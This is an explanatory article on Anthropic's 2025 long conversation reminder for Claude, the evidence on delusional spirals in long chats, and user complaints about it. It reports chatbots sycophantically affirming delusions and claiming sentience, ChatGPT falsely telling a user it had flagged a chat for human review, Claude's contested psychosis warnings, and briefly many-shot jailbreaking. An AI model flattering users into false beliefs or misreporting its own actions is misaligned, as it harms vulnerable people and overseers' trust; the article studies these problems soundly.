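# The 2025 dispute over Claude's long conversation reminder

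## What the reminder said and how it reached Claude

The long conversation reminder is a block of about 500 words of instructions that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, began adding in 2025 to the end of users' messages in long chats on Claude.ai, its website for the general public. The block is enclosed in "long_conversation_reminder" tags. In it, Anthropic told Claude to stop opening replies with praise, to examine users' ideas critically, and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. The company was worried about delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a chatbot repeatedly affirms a user's false and growing beliefs. Users objected that Anthropic was treating them as mentally ill, and that Claude became cold and less useful once the reminder appeared. Critics included the design writer Bernard Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*; Mary Vale,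 co-founder of Codependent AI, a project about long-term relationships with chatbots; and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*.

### Where Claude gets its instructions

Before each reply, a chatbot such as Claude reads all the text its operator has supplied, then writes what comes next. That text begins with the system prompt, the company's instructions that the chatbot reads before the first message of every conversation. In *Claude's System Prompt*, the technology writer Breunig (2025) compares it to a program's settings. A system prompt can set the tone of the replies, describe the tools the model may use, and supply facts missing from its training data. After a user got Claude to reveal its system prompt in May 2025, Breunig put its length at 16,739 words, against 2,218 for one of OpenAI's ChatGPT models. That count includes the tool descriptions, which Anthropic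 leaves out of the much shorter system prompts it publishes.

The published prompts apply to Claude.ai and the mobile apps. Anthropic notes on the page where they appear that they do not apply to the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. Developers who use the API write the opening instructions themselves. The reminder seems to have followed the same division. Vale, who talks to Claude both on the website and through her own program, reports that the reminder belongs to the website and does not appear in the same form through the API.

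The chat window did not show users that a reminder had arrived, but they could find it in Claude's visible reasoning, the written thinking that the model produces before its answer. Claude.ai users can open and read this reasoning. Fitzgerald describes reading the instructions there as they came in, during work he considered productive. Users could therefore argue about the reminder's wording as well as the change in Claude's tone.

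### When it appeared

Anthropic's published prompts don't include a start date for the reminder, so the date has to come from users' accounts. One of the earliest dated accounts is Vale's post of 10 September 2025, about an episode a few days before. At three in the morning, while Vale was vulnerable, Claude dropped the persona she relied on, treated it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help.

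If the reminder caused this, Anthropic was using it by the first days of September, but the connection is uncertain. In the sentences Vale later quoted from her post, she complained about clinical labels and did not mention a reminder. The link to the reminder comes from a retrospective that Codependent AI published in April 2026, which names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, its most powerful model that August, also already told Claude to break character and suggest professional help in some circumstances, so Claude could have behaved this way without the reminder.

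Complaints from late August are even harder to use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), citing Anthropic's notice, reported in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that a botched software update made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. Some users got less intelligent or malformed answers. A complaint from that week that Claude had got worse is therefore weak evidence about the reminder, unless it quotes the reminder or describes something specific to it.

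The firm date for the reminder is 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. That model's system prompt names the reminder's tags and explains what they are for. The reminder most likely started in late August or early September, though it could have started somewhat earlier.

Later that autumn, Anthropic also inserted text other than the reminder. Vale describes an October instruction for Claude to treat her as potentially malicious and to distrust the whole conversation up to that point. The reminder, as users copied it, contains no such instruction. At the end of October, Mowshowitz wrote that insertions occurred in two situations: long chats, and chats that Anthropic's systems had flagged as potentially harmful or manipulative. User complaints about "injections" from these months may refer to either.

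### The eight passages

Anthropic's published prompts describe the reminder without reproducing it. The wording comes from copies that users posted, and those copies have eight passages.

The opening passage concerns self-destructive behaviour. Claude is to avoid encouraging addiction, unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise, and harsh self-criticism, and is to refuse content that would support such behaviour even when the user asks for it. In ambiguous cases, Claude is to try to ensure that the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way. The passage does not mention reliance on Claude, emotional attachment to it or the hours a person spends with it, which is odd in a text that Anthropic reserved for long conversations. Anthropic addressed that subject in late October, in separate instructions that accompanied Claude's new memory feature. Those instructions told Claude to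 watch for "dependency indicators", and Mowshowitz objected that the examples included harmless remarks, such as telling Claude that talking to it helps.

The next three rules concern style. Claude must never begin a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, fascinating, profound or anything else positive. It should use emojis only if the user asks for them or has just used one, and even then sparingly. It should avoid emotes, which are actions written between asterisks and are common in roleplay, unless the user specifically wants them.

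The passage on theories is the longest, at close to a third of the whole. In it, Anthropic instructed Claude to evaluate any theory, claim or idea critically instead of automatically agreeing with it or praising it, and to put truth before agreeableness. If an idea is dubious, wrong, ambiguous or impossible to verify, Claude should respectfully point out the flaws and missing evidence. Claude may also critically discuss ideas that aren't meant literally, such as those in religious texts, literature or psychoanalysis, but it should acknowledge that they are not literal and help the user tell metaphor from factual claim. Finally, Claude should be kind and present its criticism as its own opinion.

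The next passage caused most of the anger. It applies when Claude notices signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms such as mania, psychosis or dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings). Claude should then avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs, state its concerns openly without sugar-coating or condescension, and perhaps suggest a professional or someone the person trusts. Under the last sentence, Claude should also stay vigilant for a growing detachment from reality "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking". This is the broadest instruction in the passage, because the others apply only after Claude notices a sign of illness, while this one requires continuous attention to people who have shown none.

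One of the two remaining passages calls for honest feedback even when the person hopes to hear something else, on the ground that kindness and objectivity together often serve long-term wellbeing best. Under the other, Claude should keep track of whether it is roleplaying, and should break character to remind the user that it is an AI if the user's wellbeing requires it or if a long roleplay seems to be causing confusion about what Claude is.

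A model asked to repeat its instructions can run different texts together, so this copy may not be exact. Such a mix-up would be hard to spot here because the system prompt held nearly the same sentences. But Fitzgerald's quotations from four of the passages (the ban on opening praise, the evaluation of theories, the signs of mania and the honest feedback) match the copy, and Anthropic confirmed at the end of September that it added reminders under exactly this tag. The wording is probably right for the period of the first complaints, though Anthropic may have changed it from one week or one model to the next.

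### Old rules, selectively repeated

All eight passages also appear, in the same order and wording, in the system prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 4.1, a model dated 5 August 2025. The reminder omits only the last sentence of the passage on self-destructive behaviour, which forbids content that goes against the person's best interests. A user of Opus 4.1 who felt that Claude had begun to watch for psychosis at the hundredth message was, strictly speaking, mistaken, because the system prompt had included that instruction from the start of the conversation.

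With Sonnet 4.5 the position changed. Anthropic rewrote the system prompt for that model and left out half of the eight passages.

| Subject of the instruction | Reminder, as users copied it | Opus 4.1 system prompt | Sonnet 4.5 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructive behaviour | Yes | Yes, with one more sentence | Yes, with one more sentence |
| No praise at the start of a reply | Yes | Yes | No |
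| Emojis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical evaluation of theories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs of mania or psychosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breaking character in roleplay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emotional support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warm, empathetic tone | No | Yes | Yes |

If Anthropic left the reminder's text unchanged, the word "reminder" was only partly accurate for Sonnet 4.5. The instructions not to open with praise and to criticise theories would have first reached the model mid-conversation, so a user would have had good reason to notice a change in its manner.

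The last two rows of the table may help to explain why users found Claude colder. The Opus 4.1 prompt includes an instruction to provide emotional support alongside accurate medical or psychological information, directly before the passage on self-destructive behaviour. A little further on, it includes another to use a natural, warm and empathetic tone in emotional conversations and when someone wants advice. The reminder, which begins with the passage on self-destructive behaviour, omits both. Anthropic mostly repeated the instructions on restraint and scrutiny, so late in a chat Claude had received instructions to criticise much more recently than instructions to be warm.

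This is an inference from comparing the texts, and Anthropic has not given it as the cause. It is open to doubt, because the warm lines never left the system prompt and the reminder has softer phrases of its own, such as the request for kindness and an aside about "remaining compassionate and helpful". The ban on opening praise alone might explain much of the change in tone. Running the same long chats twice, once with the original reminder and once with the two warm lines added, could settle the question.

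### Placement and trigger

Anthropic briefly explained the reminder in the Sonnet 4.5 system prompt, writing that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." It then told Claude that a set of reminders may appear inside the tags, and that Anthropic adds them to the end of the person's message. Anthropic used the same notice for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from October.

That weakness explains why Anthropic put the reminder at the end of the user's latest message. The system prompt comes at the start of the text Claude reads, and in a long chat tens of thousands of words can separate it from the newest message. Anthropic could do little about that distance except repeat the rules near the end, where they are among the last things Claude reads before it writes.

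It also means that Anthropic's words arrived inside a message that otherwise belonged to the user. Codependent AI argues that the model cannot tell the reminder apart from a request that the user typed. That goes too far for Sonnet 4.5, since tags mark off the text and the system prompt identifies its author. The argument is stronger for Opus 4.1, because the published prompt for that model never mentions the tags. Claude had to work out from the text alone who was speaking and why, so some confusion between Anthropic's suspicions and the user's wishes would not be surprising.

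Anthropic's prompt for Sonnet 4.5 told Claude to follow the reminder if it was relevant and otherwise to "continue normally", an instruction Opus 4.1 lacked. This gave Sonnet 4.5 explicit permission to ignore the lines on psychosis while helping someone with a spreadsheet. But the rules about emojis and how to begin a reply were relevant to every reply, so even a Claude that judged relevance perfectly would have become plainer in its manner with a user in excellent health.

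Much about the trigger is unpublished. Anthropic's notice refers to "long conversations" without giving a length in messages or words. Codependent AI asserts that the reminder arrives once a chat passes a length threshold, or after a classifier flags something. A classifier is a small model that scans messages for a given kind of content and triggers a response when it finds some. This claim is written in the voice of Simon, the Claude-based persona that Vale writes with, and a language model's description of its own inputs is poor evidence of what Anthropic's servers do. Length must have played some part, given the name of the tag and the pattern of the complaints. Mowshowitz points out that Claude.ai also capped the length of chats, at a limit he thought absurdly short, so the reminder operated somewhere between an unknown threshold and that cap.

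How often the reminder recurred is also unknown. Fitzgerald saw it several times in Claude's visible reasoning while writing his article, so it recurred in at least some chats. The published prompts don't show whether Anthropic attached it to every message past the threshold or only to some, or whether old copies stayed in the transcript and accumulated.

### A fifty-message chat, with and without the reminder

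Suppose that in September 2025 someone is talking to Opus 4.1 on Claude.ai about their own idea that space is filled with a fluid and particles are knots in it. After fifty messages, half of them Claude's, the user sends a twelve-word message asking whether the fluid's density could also account for dark matter.

Claude does not carry the earlier discussion in its head from one reply to the next. With each new message the software sends a full copy of the transcript, as Willison explains in a note on how such chats work. Nor does Claude know anything about this person from other days. At that time every chat on Claude.ai began as a blank slate, without a stored profile or history, according to research by Shlok Khemani that Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, summarised. Without the reminder, and leaving aside the tool descriptions, Claude therefore reads the following, in this order:

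1. The system prompt. This includes the line on a warm tone, the passage on evaluating theories and the passage on mania and psychosis.
2. The user's first message, which sets out the idea, and Claude's first reply.
3. The other forty-eight messages, in full.
4. The fifty-first message, with its twelve-word question.

With the reminder, the first three items stay the same (unless earlier messages already carry copies of the reminder). The fourth becomes much longer:

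1. The system prompt, as before.
2. The first message and Claude's first reply, as before.
3. The other forty-eight messages, as before.
4. The fifty-first message: the twelve-word question, then an opening tag, the eight passages and a closing tag.

The user typed twelve words, but the reminder brought the message Claude received to more than five hundred. Claude has an instruction to criticise weak theories with or without the reminder. Without it, that instruction is fifty messages back, and if Claude has spent twenty-five replies helping to build up the fluid theory, the most recent examples it has to follow are its own encouraging replies. Claude may well go on to sketch how the density could explain dark matter. With the reminder, the instruction comes after those replies, so Claude is more likely to skip the compliment and ask what the theory predicts that existing physics does not,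 or to point out that nobody has yet written down an equation for the fluid.

This is probably the better reply to the physics. The difficulty is that the lines on mania and psychosis arrive in the same block whether or not they fit. They are relevant if the user has written that they have stopped sleeping and that the fluid has chosen them to reveal it, but not if the user is a retired engineer with a hobby, and Claude has only the transcript to tell the two apart. Anthropic later told Sonnet 4.5 to carry on as normal when the reminder did not apply, but Opus 4.1 had to make that judgment without this instruction.

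## Why Anthropic wanted Claude to watch for delusion in long chats

The one reason Anthropic gave for the reminder in its published prompts was that Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation. This explains why the company repeated some rules, but not why it chose the ones about psychosis and flattery. The mental-health rationale is an inference from the reminder's text and Anthropic's other statements.

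The earliest clue is a June 2025 study of 131,484 emotional conversations with Claude, in which Anthropic named the reinforcement of delusions by AI as a critical subject for separate research. The study came about two months before the first complaints. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) recounts how press reports of harm from heavy chatbot use grew from a few to many over that summer. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards worked mainly on single exchanges and could miss problems that build up over many. That statement came too late to prove the original motive, but it is consistent with a particular concern about long chats.

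The rationale has two premises, that instructions have less effect as a chat grows and that delusional spirals develop in long chats. The first alone would have given Anthropic a reason to repeat its rules on tone, but Anthropic needed the second to justify telling Claude to look for signs of illness.

### How instructions lose force

A model can read only a limited stretch of text, called its context window, and loses anything outside it. The original ChatGPT had room for about 3,000 words, according to Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150,000 words, so in most chats the system prompt stays inside the window and the model does not literally forget it.

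But as a chat grows, more and more text besides the system prompt influences the model, because it also picks up patterns from the rest of the window, which researchers call in-context learning. Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which models gave such material more weight as it accumulated, to the point of overriding patterns from their training. Attackers exploit this in "many-shot jailbreaking" by filling the window with examples of a model giving forbidden answers. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to give another. Even when a user isn't attempting a jailbreak, Claude's own agreeable replies may make further agreement more likely in the same way.

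OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in August 2025, when it said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in detail a year later. It used chat logs from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, cut into stretches of up to 20 messages and replayed to newer models, including three versions of Claude. Each model replied to every user message, with the original chatbot's earlier replies left in the conversation. Another model then checked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

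The researchers tested the effect of length by putting more of the original conversation before the same stretch. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After separating the effect of length from that of the chatbot's earlier bad replies, they estimated that every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and that of relationship behaviour, such as declaring romantic feelings, by about six. The rate of discouraging harm fell by about four points.

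Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. Moore and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of conversation length on sycophancy from zero. The reminder fits these findings poorly, because Anthropic gave three of its eight passages to praise, agreement and honest feedback, and none to emotional attachment, where length had the largest effect.

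DelusionEval supports the first premise only indirectly. Moore and colleagues' curves are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the effect on Claude could be larger or smaller. They also replayed the chats without the system prompts that companies use in their own apps, so they measured drift in the model's general behaviour. That is close to Anthropic's worry, but it is not the same as a model becoming less likely to follow a written rule as a chat goes on. A direct test would give Claude the same system prompt at the first message and at the hundredth, and count how often it complied.

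### Models that improved with more context

Nicholls and colleagues found that some models become safer as a delusional conversation gets longer. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of this transcript, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by test messages. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

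GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro scored as high-risk and tended to get worse as the transcript grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored as safer and intervened more strongly as it grew. They often drew on the relationship in the transcript, taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed when they changed course.

This is hard to reconcile with DelusionEval, in which GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.2, did worse with more context. The content of the extra text may explain the difference. In the Lee transcript, each added part made the illness plainer, until Lee thought he had a system administrator's power to edit reality. A cautious model therefore had more evidence to act on. The extra messages in DelusionEval, by contrast, were whatever came earlier in the person's chat. The Lee experiment is also limited because all of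 its context comes from one invented patient, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for covering only five models and using a loosely controlled script.

Nicholls and colleagues also ran their tests through the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that a chatbot can behave quite differently there than in the ordinary chat window. Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both interfaces. Another model played a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and two research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API, and it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction.

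Kirgis and colleagues did not test Claude, but their warning applies to it because Anthropic used the reminder on its website and apparently not in the API. Opus 4.5 therefore did well in the Lee experiment without the reminder, which suggests that the lines on psychosis were mostly unnecessary for this model. That result is a poor guide to Opus 4.1, the model behind many of the first complaints, which Nicholls and colleagues did not test.

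### How a spiral develops

Delusional spirals are closely linked to sycophancy. Anthropic's 2026 post *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* equates sycophancy with excessive validation or praise. Nicholls and colleagues use a distinction more relevant to the reminder, between open praise and a subtler habit of adopting the user's view of the world. Anthropic's ban on opening compliments addresses only open praise. A chatbot could follow it and still help someone elaborate a delusion, which is presumably why the reminder also has a long passage on testing theories.

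A typical delusional spiral begins with a practical task or a general question and moves towards personal or philosophical subjects. The user suggests an idea, and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. The user takes the detail as confirmation and returns with a bolder version. Friends, family and doctors may gradually begin to seem less credible than the chatbot. Anthropic's instruction that Claude stay vigilant even when a chat begins with "seemingly harmless thinking" fits this pattern.

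*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and that researchers have not established that chatbots cause it. Most people in the reported cases had delusions, often grandiose, without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a typical psychotic illness. Some had earlier psychiatric problems, used stimulants or had stopped sleeping, while others had no psychiatric history.

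One of the best documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, who was using ChatGPT in May 2025. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that they ran to more than a million words.

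*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks, after realising the truth, asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm, and they replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler recommends that companies give their chatbots an accurate list of their own features, test whether the chatbots describe themselves honestly, and staff their support teams to handle such reports.

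Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Software could therefore detect warning signs in the chatbot's messages without anyone having to judge Brooks's state of mind. In the reminder's passage on psychosis, Anthropic instead told Claude to watch the user.

The broadest evidence that Brooks was not an extreme exception comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of them came from a support group, and others had told their stories to journalists. The researchers listed 28 features, had a model label the messages for them, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and presented themselves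 as sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in the longer conversations. Moore and colleagues leave open whether such messages kept people talking or whether long conversations weakened the chatbots' safeguards. Anthropic's rationale holds only if the second explanation is at least partly right. The logs come almost entirely from ChatGPT. DelusionEval draws on the same logs, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

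### Whether length is a good sign of risk

In the chat logs, people in delusional spirals tend to have very long conversations. Anthropic's trigger depended on the reverse, that people in very long conversations are unusually likely to be in a spiral. The logs can't establish this because Moore and colleagues deliberately collected cases that had gone wrong, with no comparison group of people who spent three hundred messages on a novel or a piece of software and were fine.

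For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that Claude might be distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which users brought speculative or unfalsifiable theories and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Anthropic had targeted this behaviour in the reminder's passage on theories, but Claude was still doing it months after the reminder appeared.

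Anthropic's figure of 1 in 1,300 covers more than delusional spirals. It also includes conversations in which Claude confirmed, without caveats, a worried user's guess that they had a rare disease, which can happen in a single reply. Anthropic measured the potential for harm because it had no way to confirm what happened to people afterwards. Nicholls and colleagues call the rate comparable to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The percentages are close, but Anthropic's is a share of conversations rather than users.

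In the summary, Anthropic broke its results down by subject but not by conversation length. About 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, as did about 5.6% of those on health. The rate was under 1% for science and technology and close to zero for software development. A long programming session therefore seems a poor reason to start looking for psychosis. Subject alone would also be an imperfect guide. Brooks believed he had found security flaws in the internet, so a filter might have classified much of his conversation as technology.

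Anthropic could not rely on users to report the problem either. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. This is an argument for an automatic safeguard, whatever triggers it.

*Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a later Anthropic study, could be read as evidence against watching heavy users. It reported that users' wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on Claude.ai, active minutes, active days, number of conversations and length of time as a customer had almost no relationship to wellbeing. People who used AI deliberately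 rather than out of habit scored higher on every measure, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.36.

None of those usage measures captures the length of a single chat. Someone who talks to Claude for six hours once a month is a light user, but may be more likely to see the reminder than a heavy user who asks thirty short questions a day. The survey was also too small to reveal much about delusion. If 0.07% of Claude's users were affected, a sample of 2,192 would include one or two of them, and they might be less inclined than others to fill in a questionnaire. The study is also correlational. As Europa Press (2026) reported in *La forma en que las personas usan la IA*, Anthropic itself said it could not tell whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else influences both.

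In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence that how much people use AI can affect them. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely, and the difference persisted two weeks after they started using AI again. But loneliness is very different from delusion, and the experiment varied total use, so it does not show whether the hundredth message of a chat is riskier than the tenth.

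A company could also respond to what people write instead of how long they have been writing. In an experiment described in *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers scored users' messages for language associated with delusion and adapted the chatbot's replies to the current score. This substantially reduced the buildup of such language over a conversation. Scoring messages this way would probably flag some novelists and mystics by mistake, but it would be unlikely to interrupt a long debugging session.

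## What users objected to, and how well the objections hold

Almost all records of the objections are users' own accounts, in posts, essays and a petition. Large news outlets do not seem to have covered the dispute, although Fortune later published *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), about people whom Claude kept telling to go to bed.

The petition's title was "Anthropic, remove the long conversation reminder (LCR) as it actively harms users". Codependent AI dates it to late 2025 and gives no number of signatures. Users who liked a plainer Claude, or never noticed a change, had little reason to write about it. The accounts therefore show what some users disliked, but not how many.

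### Treating healthy people as ill

Mary Vale gives the fullest account of this complaint. One night in early September 2025, Claude dropped the persona she relied on and suggested professional help. Vale wrote that Claude had drifted towards clinical labels, and that "a chatbot is not your psychiatrist". She also argued that taking away a persona in the middle of an emotional conversation is harmful in itself. Claude later apologised profusely and agreed that it had been wrong to treat her that way. The apology is weak evidence that Claude had been wrong, because a model that tends to agree with users might have apologised even if its concern had been justified.

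Anthropic's best defence is that it told Claude to voice concern only after noticing signs of illness. Vale says she was in a vulnerable state that night, and Claude had only the text of the chat to judge by. A worried friend with so little information might have suggested the same thing.

Even so, most warnings of this kind would probably go to people who are well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 out of 100,000 long chats involve a user who is losing touch with reality. If Claude notices 90 of them and wrongly voices concern in 2% of the other 99,900 chats, it gives about 2,000 mistaken warnings and 90 correct ones.

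| Invented figures | User losing touch with reality | User well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude voices concern | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Claude does not | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

This Claude identifies 90% of real cases and wrongly warns 2% of healthy users, yet only about 4% of its warnings are correct. Healthy users so outnumber real cases that the 2% error rate produces far more warnings than the real cases do.

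The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, about 31% of the warnings would be right. But the reminder recurred in at least some chats, which gave Claude several chances to make the same mistake. If the risk were 2% at each of ten messages, and the errors were independent, about 18% of healthy users would receive at least one false alarm.

A safeguard can be worth having even if most of its warnings are wrong, as with a smoke alarm that usually goes off because of burnt toast. In the example, there are about 22 false alarms for every real case that Claude notices. If only one in ten of the people it rightly warns acts on the warning, that rises to 222 for every person helped. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with leaving that person without help.

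Missing a case can cause serious harm. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* notes that a disproportionate number of AI psychosis cases are first episodes, and cites research in which early psychotherapy substantially reduced the share of at-risk people who developed psychosis. This supports Anthropic's instruction to stay alert before the signs are obvious. But that research tested therapy, and a remark from Claude helps only if it leads someone to seek help.

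The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how Claude responds. A sentence of concern followed by a normal answer would annoy many people and harm few. Losing a source of comfort at three in the morning is much worse, and 222 such nights would be a lot of harm to cause in order to help one person. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic said its newest models were better at acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them, which should make mistakes less harmful.

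A company can also reduce false alarms by choosing more carefully which chats to examine. OpenAI describes a system for ChatGPT that writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Suppose a similar filter picked out 1,000 of the 100,000 chats, including 90 of the 100 real cases. With the same error rates as before, Claude would notice 81 of those and raise about 18 false alarms, so about 82% of its warnings would be right. That estimate is optimistic, because a novelist's chat that the filter wrongly picked out would be more likely than average to mislead Claude too. The filter would also miss ten real cases, so Claude would never examine them.

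Vale's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of how Claude raised its concern and of a trigger that depended on conversation length. It's a weaker argument for removing the passage on psychosis. It's impossible to judge without the transcript whether Vale's own case was a false alarm. Anthropic later told Claude that reasonable disagreement with it is not detachment from reality, which suggests the company saw a risk of false alarms too.

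### Making Claude worse at its work

Users who called Claude worse could mean that it was colder, that it was distracted, or that its answers were less correct.

The claim that Claude's tone changed is the easiest to accept, because Anthropic asked for the change. Fitzgerald describes Claude turning from a partner into a hostile critic. A reply without compliments isn't hostile in itself, and someone whose theory has a serious flaw is usually better off hearing about it. But the ban on opening praise applied to good work as well as bad, so Claude could not begin by telling a user that an idea was good, even when this was true and useful to know.

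On distraction, Fitzgerald quotes an unnamed user who said that their long chats with Claude all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were, which made Claude unusable for "iterative alignment". Fitzgerald created Iterative Alignment Theory, a framework about how people and AI refine their thinking through feedback, so this user was probably not a typical customer. The problem is still plausible, because once someone has brought up the reminder, each new copy gives the user and Claude another reason to return to it. Someone who was debugging a website and never opened Claude's reasoning would have been less likely to have this problem.

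There is no good evidence on whether the answers became less correct. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of Claude with and without the reminder. A useful one would continue the same long chats with no addition, with the reminder, and with a neutral text of the same length. Graders who did not know which version they were reading could score correctness and tone separately. The neutral text would show whether adding 500 words does any harm regardless of their content.

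Without such a test, it is hard to separate the reminder from other causes, and there was a strong rival in exactly those weeks. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes a decline in Claude's answers during August and early September to three infrastructure bugs:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and the share peaked at 16% on 31 August.
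- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- **Faulty word selection.** An update, also on 25 August, exposed an older bug that could exclude the most probable next word from consideration. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

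Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Claude.ai among the affected services. A user could easily have mistaken the first bug for the reminder, because after one request went to the wrong server, the next ones in the chat were likely to go there too. Claude could therefore get worse partway through a conversation and stay worse.

But the bugs can't explain the whole dispute. None of them would make Claude bring up psychosis, or drop its opening praise while its answers stayed fluent. Anthropic had also deployed the fixes by 18 September, and users kept objecting to the reminder after that.

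In the postmortem, Anthropic wrote that the problems users had reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". This is plausible for garbled text and broken code, but too broad for complaints about tone, which Anthropic had changed on purpose. The company also admitted that its own tests had missed the decline users noticed, so a lack of measurements is weak evidence that the reminder did no harm.

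A later episode is another reason to take such complaints seriously. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a new wave of them to three changes it had made to its coding and office tools. One of them deliberately reduced how much reasoning Claude Code did by default, to speed up replies. This shows that Anthropic's product decisions, as well as its bugs, can make Claude worse.

Long chats may also go badly without any reminder. Willison (2025) quoted advice to users of Claude Code to start afresh often, because Claude "gets dumber" as a conversation grows. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but it means that a decline late in a chat isn't enough to show that the reminder caused it. Users had good reason to blame the reminder when Claude became colder, but much less reason to blame it for wrong answers.

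### Too hidden and too visible

Fitzgerald mainly objects that users could read the reminder in Claude's visible reasoning. The article compares them to a diner who overhears the manager telling the waiter to stop being friendly to table 7 and to watch for signs of trouble. Fitzgerald says that seeing these instructions made users doubt their own thinking, and wants companies to build safety measures into a model's training and systems users never see.

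Codependent AI makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic added the text silently. A commenter on Fitzgerald's original post also wrote that "surveillance is surveillance", rejecting the idea that moving such measures into the background would make them ethical.

Fitzgerald's demands also conflict with each other, because Anthropic can't get users' consent to a safeguard while hiding it from them. The article calls for invisible safeguards, but it also asks Anthropic to give users clear information about changes in Claude's behaviour, get their explicit consent beforehand, and let them opt out of individual safety features.

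Anthropic could resolve part of the conflict by describing on a settings page what Claude watches for and why, while keeping the instructions themselves out of the visible reasoning. Users would then know about the policy without having to read about psychosis in the middle of their work. This would not satisfy people who object to the monitoring itself or who want to know exactly when it affects a reply.

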